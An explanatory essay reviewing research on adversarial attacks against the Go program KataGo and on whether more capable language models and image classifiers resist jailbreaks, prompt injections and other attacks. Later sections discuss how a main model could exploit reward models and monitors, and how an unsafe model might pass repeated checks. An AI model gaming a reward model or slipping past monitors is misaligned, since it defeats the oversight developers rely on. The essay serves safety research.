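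The fairest comparison is between the original cyclic adversary and the atari adversary, which share their first 164 GPU-days of training. After about 1,200 GPU-days, the original won 94% of its games against the patched 2022 network at 4,096 visits. After 1,401 GPU-days, the atari adversary won only 4% against the final victim with the same search. At 256 visits, however, the atari adversary was winning more than 60% after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original learned to beat the 2022 network. Iterated training therefore seems to have greatly increased the compute needed to train a new attack against a long search, but not against a short one. Each adversary comes from a single training run, so luck may explain part of the difference.

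Adapting an existing attack still took relatively little compute. KataGo used about 8,000 GPU-days of training between the December 2023 and May 2024 networks, mostly on ordinary play. The big adversary needed only 293 GPU-days to beat the May 2024 network most of the time. Wang and colleagues had thought that much more training on rings might eventually make attacking KataGo take too much compute, because each gain in win rate took more compute against the May 2023 network than against the undefended one. The big adversary's result gives no sign that KataGo was approaching that point a year later.

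### Are stronger networks less vulnerable?

The original cyclic adversary fails against KataGo's earliest checkpoint but beats both the checkpoint from a quarter of the way through training and the 2022 network. KataGo therefore became much stronger over the last three quarters of its training without becoming safe from this adversary.

The continuous adversary gives a clearer comparison. It trained against networks from August to December 2023 and also beat networks of the same design going back to March. It kept beating new networks until the developers trained KataGo on positions from its games.

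Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 and May 2024 networks are only 16 Elo points apart at 64 visits, so the stronger one would win about 52% of their games. This gap is far too small to explain why the attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, so the added positions are the likely cause. The final victim of iterated training also beats the original cyclic adversary, although it is weaker than the 2022 network in ordinary play.

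The vision-transformer program became more vulnerable to ring attacks as it grew stronger. Whenever the researchers moved to a larger network, the attackers' win rates fell, because the new network started with random weights. The rates rose again quickly as the new network learned from the smaller one's games.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of strength. Between 2022 and 2024, KataGo's networks changed in size and design, and their training included a growing number of ring positions. Most of the comparisons also use an existing attacker, which may lose to a network only because it never trained against that network. A cleaner test, which neither research team ran, would train several networks of different strengths on the same kinds of games, then train a new attacker against each with the same budget.

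KataGo's developers warn users that a strong network may still have known weaknesses. Their page *Extra Networks* (2025) describes FD3, a network that competitive users trained further in private. In normal games it was probably at least as strong as the official networks of April 2025, but it may lack later fixes for particular blind spots. Another network on the page seems to have been trained specifically to beat superhuman opponents, and the developers caution that it may play badly when it is behind or in unfamiliar positions. They give no test results to support either warning.

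### KataGo's networks in 2026

Even the 2024 research didn't test KataGo's strongest design. In May 2024, KataGo's developers released the first of a series of larger networks, which they expected to be by far the strongest for a given number of visits. Tseng and colleagues attacked a smaller network from the same month because running the larger ones would have required updating their modified version of KataGo.

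KataGo has improved a great deal since then. In March 2026, a contributor known as hzy released a strong network trained mostly on KataGo's public data with a new training algorithm. A much larger network followed in April, with help from the company ZhiziGo, and was still the strongest on KataGo's training site in early July.

The developers then moved to transformers. In a release note earlier in the year, they had described transformer training as experimental, and KataGo's playing program could not yet run transformers. The version released on 29 July could run them, and the developers described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier ones. In late August they began switching self-play to transformers, and by mid-November a transformer topped the ratings on KataGo's site. The developers believe that training problems still limit these networks and that fixing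 those problems will bring further gains.

These ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they would not reveal a weakness that all the networks share. Nobody appears to have published a test of the spring or summer networks against cyclic attacks.

The win rates from 2024 can't be carried over to the newest KataGo networks, which have a different structure. KataGo's total number of training examples has also grown by about half since the May 2024 network. The indirect evidence is mixed. The vision-transformer program was vulnerable to cyclic attacks, but the hybrid network that Ju and colleagues built resisted the original cyclic adversary better than a purely convolutional network did.

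New attackers won at least 47% of their games at 4,096 visits against each of the three KataGo networks that researchers targeted after the ring training began. A new attacker would therefore likely find a way to beat the 2026 networks, but nobody knows how often it would win or how much training it would need.

### Where greater strength does protect

A perfect player can't be exploited, so greater strength must eventually remove these weaknesses. Play on small boards may show what this would look like. KataGo's developer considers 8-by-8 Go tentatively solved, because KataGo finds most of the best opening lines. Tseng and colleagues found that none of their attackers won with a ring or gift attack on boards smaller than 11 by 11, and the atari adversary needed a board of at least 15 by 15. The few wins on the smallest boards came from ordinary play, probably helped by bonus points that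 favoured Black.

The attackers played few of their training games on small boards, including less than 1% on 8 by 8, so more training there might have found a successful attack. Still, a smaller board gives an attacker less room to form a ring and has fewer positions that the program could evaluate incorrectly.

On the full board, more capability has protected KataGo well against traps that a search can follow to the end, but much less against rings.

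## Do more capable AI systems outside Go become harder to exploit?

Researchers have studied this question in language models and image classifiers. Developers can make these systems more capable with a larger model, more training or more computation for each answer. None of these methods reliably protects them from attack by itself, although giving language models more time to reason helps against some attacks. Training on attacks helps more consistently, but it takes a lot of computation and protects poorly against other kinds of attack.

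The studies of language models mostly measure two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to give help it should refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, and the model follows them. The attack success rate is usually the share of attempts that work.

### Larger models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Adam Gleave and Tom Tseng worked on both this study and the Go attacks. The researchers turned most of the models into classifiers for simple tasks, such as recognising spam. Each attack added a short string to a text that the model had classified correctly, to try to make the model change its answer.

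Among models not trained on attacks, larger ones were only sometimes more robust. When the task was to tell whether a film review was positive, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But in spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. In a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference.

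The researchers then used adversarial training. In each round, they attacked the current model and trained it on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Larger models needed fewer examples to become equally robust, but they used more computation overall because each example took more computation to process.

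This training used strings at the end of the text. When the attacker placed the string slightly earlier, the larger models kept most of their protection, while the smaller ones benefited less. When the string came at the beginning, the training did not reliably protect any model. KataGo had a similar problem when attackers built rings unlike those it had trained on.

Howe and colleagues also compared what each side has to spend. For each model size, they plotted the attack compute A needed for a 2% success rate against the compute D used for adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, the trend lines had a slope s below 1, which means that

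A ∝ D^s

If s were 0.5, for example, and a defender doubled D, the attacker would need only 2^0.5 ≈ 1.4 times as much compute to succeed as often. An attacker who also doubled their compute would succeed more often. The attacker had this advantage at every size tested, but it shrank as the models grew. If the trend continues, sufficiently large models could take more compute to attack than to defend. The slope describes how the attacker's required compute grows with the defender's, so it doesn't contradict the Go experiment in which training the attackers took far more compute than training the defenders.

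How much more computation it takes to attack a larger model also depends on the type of attack. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured the computation an attacker needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. From the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to the 7-billion-parameter one, this increased by a factor of 20 for an attack that uses the model's weights to optimise its text, but only by a factor of 2.8 for one that tries ready-made phrasings.

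Most of the twentyfold rise probably comes from running a model about 15 times as large. The larger model resisted the optimised attack somewhat better. Within ten attempts, the attack succeeded on 73% of the requests, compared with 99% for the smallest model. But the ready-made phrasings still succeeded on 94%, and an attacker can choose the method that takes fewer resources.

Further training can make a model easier to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, after successive stages of training. The ready-made phrasings succeeded on 50% of requests after the model learned from example answers, 67% after it trained on comparisons between answers, and 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

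### Models from different developers

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 leading models to break their rules. They succeeded against every model. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but there were large exceptions. For example, GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, but was not correspondingly harder to attack.

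Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the competition, discussed its results in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*. Capability scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies attributed progress against jailbreaks mainly to developers' effort and investment. The time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a fortyfold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, which is probably the same comparison.

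A later competition gave a similar result. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the models, the correlation between success rate and scores on a test of difficult science questions was −0.31 (−1 would mean that robustness rose perfectly in line with capability). With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.3, so the result doesn't rule out a strong protective effect.

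Within Anthropic's Claude family, the larger and more capable models were also more robust, but this pattern did not hold across developers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same science score, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more for its robustness than its capability does.

Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other language models, while none of those that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The models therefore nearly form a single ranking from easiest to hardest to attack. The Go programs differed in this respect, since an adversary trained against a strong network often lost to a much weaker one.

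*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on computer tasks with malicious instructions planted in files and other material. Attack success rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% and correlated weakly and negatively (−0.28) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. The newest models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

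Very weak models complicate these comparisons because they may be unable to do what the attacker wants. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the smallest Qwen3 model followed planted instructions only 0.1% of the time, but it also scored only 10.2% on its ordinary tasks. Both figures rose sharply for mid-sized models. Including models this weak can make it look as if capability makes models easier to exploit, even if it makes them harder to exploit once they can do the tasks.

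### When the target is more capable than the attacker

The strongest evidence that more capable AI systems are harder to exploit comes from Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target language models, after removing the safety training that would have made the attackers refuse. The attackers used methods modelled on human persuasion, such as role-play and emotional appeals.

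More capable attackers succeeded more often. Against a given target, success dropped sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker on MMLU-Pro. Panfilov and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve relating success to the gap in scores, and predicted that human attackers, whose ability stays roughly fixed, will become less effective as models improve.

This seems to contradict the Go results, where an adversary that played like a novice beat a superhuman program. The results probably differ because the attackers found their methods differently. The language models relied on general skill and had up to 25 steps for each harmful request. The Go adversary learned its victim's mistakes by playing about a million games against it, and an attacker with that much practice doesn't need to be more capable than its target.

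The prediction about people is also uncertain because it uses an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898 to represent a human attacker, and that test doesn't measure how well someone finds weaknesses by trial and error. More capable models may also have had better safety training, which developers rarely describe in enough detail to compare. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their capability predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues see this as a sign that heavy safety training can make up for lower capability.

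### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and letting them write more is the closest equivalent to giving a Go program more visits. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, OpenAI's Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this made o1-preview and o1-mini harder to exploit, without training either model on the attacks.

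In one set of tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked section of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried, for example, to make the model answer 42 or add one to the correct answer. In many of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also helped against an AI attacker that made up to 25 attempts and learned from its failures.

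The researchers also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. The attackers succeeded at every level, but they needed an average of 22.6 attempts per success at the highest level, compared with 11.0 at the lowest. The three middle levels differed little from one another. Each average comes from only 20 successful attacks.

Zaremba and colleagues found several cases where longer reasoning didn't help:

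- When a policy was ambiguous, the AI attacker could often reword a harmful request until answering it no longer clearly broke the rules. The researchers blamed this on a mismatch between the model's policy and the program that graded its answers.
- An attacker could sometimes persuade a model, especially o1-mini, to reason less than usual.
- At a given setting, the longest 5% of reasoning texts usually went with more successful attacks than texts of typical length, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.
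- Reasoning did little against images altered to fool a different model. The success rate fell only from 46% to 39%, according to McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the main experiment with 12 open models. (This is Tong Wu, not KataGo's developer.) One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of planted instructions when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and about 75% when the limit was 16,000. Refusals of openly harmful requests hardly changed as the limit rose.

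The result reversed when Wu and colleagues ignored the final answer and judged only what the model wrote in its reasoning. In the test with planted instructions, another model's robustness fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. If each token has the same small chance p of revealing or repeating something it shouldn't, the chance that this happens at least once in L tokens is

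1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The damage depends on whether the attacker can read the reasoning and what they want from it.

Reasoning can also help when the purpose of a request is hidden. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), models had to work out a harmful request from pieces of a long text. The share of safe responses rose from 27.0% with low reasoning effort to 64.6% with medium and 80.4% with high. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) found that most of the nine reasoning models it tested resisted repeated pressure better than ordinary models, but that misleading suggestions worked on all nine.

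McDonald and colleagues think reasoning protects a model only if the model can already make sense of the attacked input. They told three models to ignore text in an image while an attacker adjusted the pixels to make them repeat it. The instruction made it harder to attack a model with extensive adversarial training, but didn't help a model with none. Longer search in Go has a similar limitation, because the search relies on the network that misjudges the ring.

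### Image classifiers

Image classifiers have the longest record of adversarial training. The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as cats and ships, and lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The best classifiers get nearly 100% of the unaltered pictures right. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that accuracy on attacked pictures rose from 44% to 71% in about six years, and that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training.

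Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% and estimated how far more computation could take the same methods. They trained classifiers of different sizes on different amounts of artificial data and fitted a formula to the error:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other symbols are constants that the researchers estimated. B and E depend on the quality of the pictures. Larger N and D shrink the first two terms, but the error cannot fall below E.

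The formula predicts that accuracy on attacked pictures will level off near 90%, about the accuracy people reached in a small test. Many of the remaining errors occur because about a tenth of the altered pictures no longer look like their original category.

Reaching human performance would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. The 74% classifier took just over 10^21, so this estimate extrapolates across almost nine powers of ten and could be far off. It also assumes current methods, and Bartoldson and colleagues expect better algorithms to matter more than scale.

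### Fixed and adaptive attacks

As in Go, a defence for a language model may stop known attacks but fail against adaptive ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences that relied on carefully arranged prompts, a standard set of attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but an automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

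The studies of capability differ in how far they let the attacker adapt:

| Study | What varied | How the attack adapted | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Model | Mostly prewritten | Weak link with capability |
| Wu and colleagues | Reasoning length | Fixed test sets | Large gains on some tasks, none on harmful requests |
| Zaremba and colleagues | Reasoning length | Some fixed, some adaptive | Large gains on clear tasks, little on ambiguous ones |
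| Panfilov and colleagues | Attacker and target | Up to 25 steps per request | Strong gain once the target is more capable |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Model | People tried new attacks after seeing the results | Weak link with capability |
| Howe and colleagues | Size and adversarial training | New strings for each model and text | Unreliable gain from size, large gain from training |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | Size and training data | New changes for each classifier and picture | Slow gain that levels off |

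The link between capability and robustness was weak with both prewritten attacks and human attackers, so the choice of attack doesn't seem to explain why it was weak. The choice of attack matters more when measuring whether longer reasoning makes a model robust. Some fixed attacks almost stopped working on o1-preview, but people who could change their approach still succeeded after about twice as many attempts.

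None of the automated attackers in the table had nearly as much practice against a single language model as the Go adversary, which played a million games against one victim. The 2026 competition came closer because many people shared the work. They made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and roughly 60 succeeded.

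## What does the Go result imply for safeguards made from AI models?

Developers often use one AI model to check another, or to check what users ask of it. The Go result gives a reason to doubt that such a safeguard becomes secure just by becoming more capable. The argument runs:

1. Many safeguards are learned models.
2. Users or other AI systems can search for inputs that defeat them.
3. The searcher need not be more capable overall than the safeguard.
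4. Training a safeguard on known attacks may not protect it against new ones.
5. A more capable safeguard is therefore not necessarily a secure one.

### How far Go supports the premises

Many safeguards are learned models, including classifiers that screen requests and answers, reward models that score a model's output during training, and monitors that read what an AI agent does. Developers also use safeguards that aren't learned, such as cutting an agent off from the internet or requiring a person to approve each payment. The argument from Go doesn't cover those, but they have limits too. For example, the hand-written rule that kept KataGo from passing too early completely stopped the pass adversary but gave no protection against the cyclic attack.

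Whether an attacker can search for weaknesses depends on access. The original cyclic adversary could run KataGo's network on any position and played about a million games. Outsiders rarely get that much access to a company's safeguard. But once people knew the attack, they used it on FineArt, a closed program, and Kellin Pelrine needed only a few games of trial and error to adapt it to Leela Zero, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR AI. The Go result therefore supports the premise for an attacker who can practise on the safeguard or something similar, but it is weak evidence about an attacker who has only slow access that the company monitors.

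The best-supported claim is that the searcher can be weak. The adversary loses to novices, and its network is far smaller than KataGo's. The essay adds that the "adversary" may just be the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. But the Go adversary made up for its lack of skill with practice. The language models that Panfilov and colleagues tested had at most 25 steps per request, and they succeeded much less often when the target was more capable than they were. A more capable safeguard may well be safer against attackers who can't practise.

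The Go result also supports the premise that training against known attacks may not protect against new ones. Every defended program lost to some newly trained attacker, usually through a different kind of ring. Training on some ring attacks partly protected programs against others, so "may not" is more accurate than "does not".

Together, the premises support the conclusion as worded, but they don't show that any particular safeguard will probably fail. Whether one fails also depends on how much practice attackers get and how much damage the safeguard's mistakes allow.

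### FAR AI's argument about helpers

FAR AI's essay focuses more on AI systems exploiting each other than on people attacking them. It distinguishes a main system, which acts in the world, from helpers, which developers use to train or check it. Most plans for aligning advanced AI, or getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend, rely on helpers. FAR AI's best guess is that a moderately well-resourced attacker could exploit any current machine-learning system that does a non-trivial task. A main system trained against an exploitable helper could learn to satisfy the helper without doing what people want.

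The essay subjectively rates several approaches by how well the main system could exploit its helper and how strongly its training or its own goals would push it to do so.

| Approach | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a reward model's scores | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work too complex for them | Medium | High | High |
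| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification, in which a model consults copies of itself and a new model imitates the result | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools that test or inspect a model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The risk is highest when the helper model's output is the training signal for the main system. Training the main system to imitate human examples is safer because it rewards only matching those examples, but it limits the system to roughly human performance.

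Amplification resembles KataGo's training, in which the network learns to imitate its own search. The Go evidence on amplification is mixed, according to the essay, because search soon defeated the pass adversary but not the cyclic one. Developers might find better ways to amplify a model than KataGo's search, but those methods would have to work in settings with far more options and longer sequences of decisions than in Go.

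### A reward model in KataGo's place

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Like KataGo in the Go experiments, the reward model stays fixed for a time while another model trains against it, and the training reinforces whatever gets a high score.

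Write the score of an answer y as

r(y) = q(y) + e(y)

where q(y) is the answer's real quality and e(y) is the reward model's error. Training can raise the score by improving the answer or by finding answers with a large error in their favour.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 1,000 of the main model's answers is gibberish that the reward model scores above every genuine answer. If a developer generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping gibberish is 1 − 0.999^N:

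| Answers generated | Chance of keeping gibberish |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

This reward model is almost always right, but a long enough search finds its mistakes nearly every time. Reinforcement learning can go further, because it trains the main model to produce answers the reward model misjudges more often. KataGo's problem with rings is similar, since they are very rare in ordinary games but the adversary learned to create them routinely.

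Reward models make this kind of mistake. The essay cites earlier work with language models in which reward models gave high scores to gibberish. In another case, a system learned during training to look as though it was grasping an object when it wasn't, and this fooled the human judges.

Developers usually limit the problem with a penalty. Instead of the score alone, training maximises

average r(y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

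where π is the main model, π₀ is the same model before this stage of training, KL measures how far their answer probabilities have moved apart, and β sets the size of the penalty. In the example above, a model that switched entirely to gibberish would have a KL of at least ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. The switch would pay only if it raised the average score by more than 6.9β.

The Go adversary faced no penalty for straying from ordinary Go. Such a penalty might have kept it from finding the ring attack, although nobody appears to have tried this.

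### Can people correct the reward model in time?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed part of the essay's argument in the comments on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. Developers commonly collect new human comparisons while the main model trains. If the main model starts to exploit the reward model, people see the bad answers and mark them down, and the reward model learns from the correction. The reward model therefore only has to score the main model's current answers well enough until the next correction, rather than withstand every possible attack. On this view, poor robustness just means developers need more human feedback, and Greenblatt's understanding was that larger models need less of it.

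Adam Gleave, who worked on both Go studies, replied that the extra feedback could be enormous. The amount needed might grow exponentially if people have to correct most exploits one by one, but only linearly if the reward model generalises correctly from each correction. Gleave also worried that even temporarily rewarding bad behaviour could strengthen some part of the model that works against its developers, and that later training might hide that part instead of removing it. Greenblatt doubted that brief exploitation would have such dangerous effects.

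The Go results give each side some support. Developers could defend against a known attack with little compute. But new attacks worked even after nine rounds of iterated training, which fits Gleave's concern that a program might learn too little from each correction.

The corrections in Go were also unusually reliable, because the final score always shows who won. People judging a model's answers can be wrong, and scalable oversight is meant for work they can't judge unaided. So Greenblatt's argument is most convincing for answers people can easily check.

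One advantage of RLHF is that its end product is the main model, so flaws in the reward model don't matter if the feedback has led the main model to behave well. In Go, the program under attack was the end product. Greenblatt also pointed to direct preference optimisation, which trains the main model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Gleave suspected, but was not confident, that this makes the problem less visible without removing it.

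### A monitor in KataGo's place

A monitor that only checks a finished model is harder to exploit, because the model gets no training signal from fooling it and may have no information about what the check involves. The essay compares this to the original cyclic adversary's games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two programs it had never played before. It won only a few per cent of those games, but still far more than its ordinary play could explain.

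A company that has spent heavily on a model is unlikely to abandon it after one failed check. It will probably adjust the training and test again, which creates more chances for an unsafe model to pass. Suppose an unsafe model passes 5% of the time, and each new version has an independent chance. The probability that at least one of 20 unsafe versions passes is then

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The essay likens repeated testing to Pelrine's games against Leela Zero, in which he adapted after a few attempts and then won often.

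The risk is greatest if the company uses the monitor's verdicts to train the model, because the monitor is then in the same position as a reward model. The essay mentions a study of image classifiers that looked robust after training against small changes. They resisted the usual attacks but still failed on altered pictures made for a different network.

For these reasons, the essay's writers are most interested in what they call fault-tolerant alignment, which means methods that still work when some helpers have exploitable flaws. They make several suggestions:

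- Keep the main system from querying the monitors, and don't train it on their results.
- Use several kinds of check, such as adversarial testing and inspection of the model's internals, so that one attack is less likely to defeat them all.
- After correcting a reward model, return the main system to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the training, so that it doesn't keep what it learned from the exploit.

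The Go result shows why checks on a model need to be different in kind from the model itself. An amateur player would have been a better check on KataGo than a second AlphaZero-style program, because those programs also misjudge ring-shaped groups of stones.

Weaknesses in the main system can also help the people checking it. Greenblatt suggested that testers could use jailbreaks to get an AI system to reveal something it was hiding, such as a server it had already hacked. Making every system robust would remove this option, but Greenblatt thought the benefits would probably outweigh the loss.

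### Why Go may understate the problem

Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it should be one of the easier settings for building a robust system. They argue that if defences fail in Go, AI systems with more open-ended uses will probably be even harder to defend.

An attacker playing Go has at most 362 choices per turn, including passing, while an attacker writing to a language model can choose from tens of thousands of words or word parts at every step. However, many of those choices are useless to the attacker. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs an answer accurate enough to use, and a developer can restrict the length and format of requests.

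Go also has a clear winner, so developers can tell when a defence has failed. A safeguard for a language model may have to apply a vague policy, and Zaremba and colleagues found that attackers could exploit ambiguous rules even when the model reasoned for longer. But clear results help attackers too. The Go adversary learned from the result of every game, whereas someone trying to get past a hidden monitor may never find out which attempts it caught.

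Go also has no built-in trade-off between strength and robustness, whereas image classifiers may face one. The essay's example is DensePure, a leading defence in 2022, which classified 84% of ordinary pictures correctly, a level undefended classifiers had reached four years earlier. The essay calls this loss a "robustness tax". For a filter, the tax would be the harmless requests it blocks. The contrast with Go is smaller in practice, because the final victim of iterated training also became weaker at ordinary play. A developer may also accept more false alarms from a safeguard than from a product's main model.

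Finally, KataGo's defenders knew which attack to defend against. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily explain to a novice how to stop a ring attack, yet training on ring attacks did not make KataGo safe from them. The developers of a new safeguard may not know which weakness to look for. But developers of popular language models can learn from far more attackers than KataGo's developers could. A single public competition produced 1.8 million attempted attacks.

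### Why Go may overstate the problem

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The experiments also gave the attacker several advantages that real attackers often lack.

The Go attackers' biggest advantage was unlimited practice against a frozen copy of the program. A company can limit how often people query its safeguard and ban accounts that keep trying to break it. *Securing AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that research on attacking machine-learning systems tends to ignore practical obstacles such as gaining access. These obstacles are a strong reason to doubt that outsiders could repeat the Go result against a safeguard, unless they can practise on an open model with similar weaknesses. They are a much weaker reason for doubt when the safeguard is a reward model, because the training process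 supplies a huge number of attempts.

Another objection is that nobody put much effort into making KataGo robust. Its developers cared mainly about ordinary strength and gave ring positions only a few tenths of a percent of self-play games. The objection is fair for the tests on KataGo's own networks, but it applies less to iterated training, where nearly a quarter of the final victim's 28,296 GPU-days went into training attackers and learning to beat them. Still, a defender with a larger budget and a wider range of attacks might do better.

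KataGo also has to choose a move every turn, whereas a safeguard can refuse a request or ask a person to review it. But something has to trigger that review, and KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring. A rule that called for help when KataGo was uncertain would usually have reacted too late. A separate detector for unusual positions might have worked better, since the adversary's games look strange to any Go player. An attacker could then train against the detector as well, but would have to fool both models at once.

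The victim programs in the experiments also did not detect that they were under attack. Real operators can look for suspicious patterns across many requests, update a safeguard or take it offline. These measures do little against someone who practises privately and attacks once. According to the essay, attackers can also corrupt the training data of a system that learns from its users.

How much harm a mistake causes also matters. In Go, losing one large ring of stones usually loses the game. The essay gives the example of a self-driving car whose reward model gives 1 point for reaching the destination, 3 for circling the block when it sees certain stickers on road signs, and −10 for crashing. An attacker with the right stickers could delay the passengers, but crashing would still lower the car's score. A safeguard can therefore have many exploitable flaws and still prevent the worst outcomes.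 If a single successful attack could cause a disaster, as with help on a biological weapon, even a safeguard that rarely fails may not be enough.

These differences suggest that Go is the closest comparison when a system trains for a long time against a fixed reward model and people can't easily check the results. The comparison is weakest when outsiders have only a few attempts to get past a hidden monitor whose operators investigate anything suspicious.

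### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The Go research clearly supports the claim that capability does not guarantee robustness. One counterexample is enough to disprove a guarantee, and KataGo is one. Wang and colleagues conclude that "capabilities are not enough" and that making systems robust will take dedicated effort. Tseng and colleagues reach the same conclusion, as does FAR AI's essay. At least one leading developer also acts as though safeguards need separate work. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon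 depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them.

The Go evidence suggests that capability helps robustness at least somewhat. Longer search made every known attack less successful and almost completely stopped some of them. FAR AI's essay says that capabilities often improve robustness, and gives the example of image classifiers that become more robust with more general pre-training. It also suggests that the most capable systems at any given time may be especially vulnerable, because their developers haven't taken on the extra burden of making them robust (the "robustness tax"). That vulnerability would result from developers' priorities, so capability could still be helpful in itself.

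The Go result also doesn't show that robustness is unattainable. A perfect Go player exists in principle, and programs already play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully defend a Go program. Other researchers describe the problem as hard, without calling it impossible. Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that the Go work was some of the strongest evidence so far that it is hard to make advanced models reliably behave as intended. In the same article, Gleave saw little prospect of fixing jailbreaks in the near term if researchers can't solve the problem in Go.

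FAR AI's essay gives a 35% chance that nobody ever solves the robustness problem, a 20% chance of a solution before transformative AI (AI that changes society on a very large scale), and a 45% chance of a solution afterwards. It counts the problem as solved if attackers have no practical way to cause a catastrophe by exploiting AI systems, so smaller failures could continue. One commenter objected that this definition doesn't clearly separate systems that nobody can exploit from systems that nobody happens to exploit. Gleave was more pessimistic in the comments, calling robustness largely intractable and preferring systems that don't need it.

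The essay bases its hope for a late solution partly on the history of cryptography. Codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for centuries, and in 1999 they broke the standard that the United States had introduced in 1975. Its replacement, adopted in 2001, had withstood intense study for more than two decades when the essay appeared. Defences for AI models might improve in the same way, but cryptographers can choose a cipher's mathematical structure, while developers of a learned safeguard have to work with whatever rules training produces.
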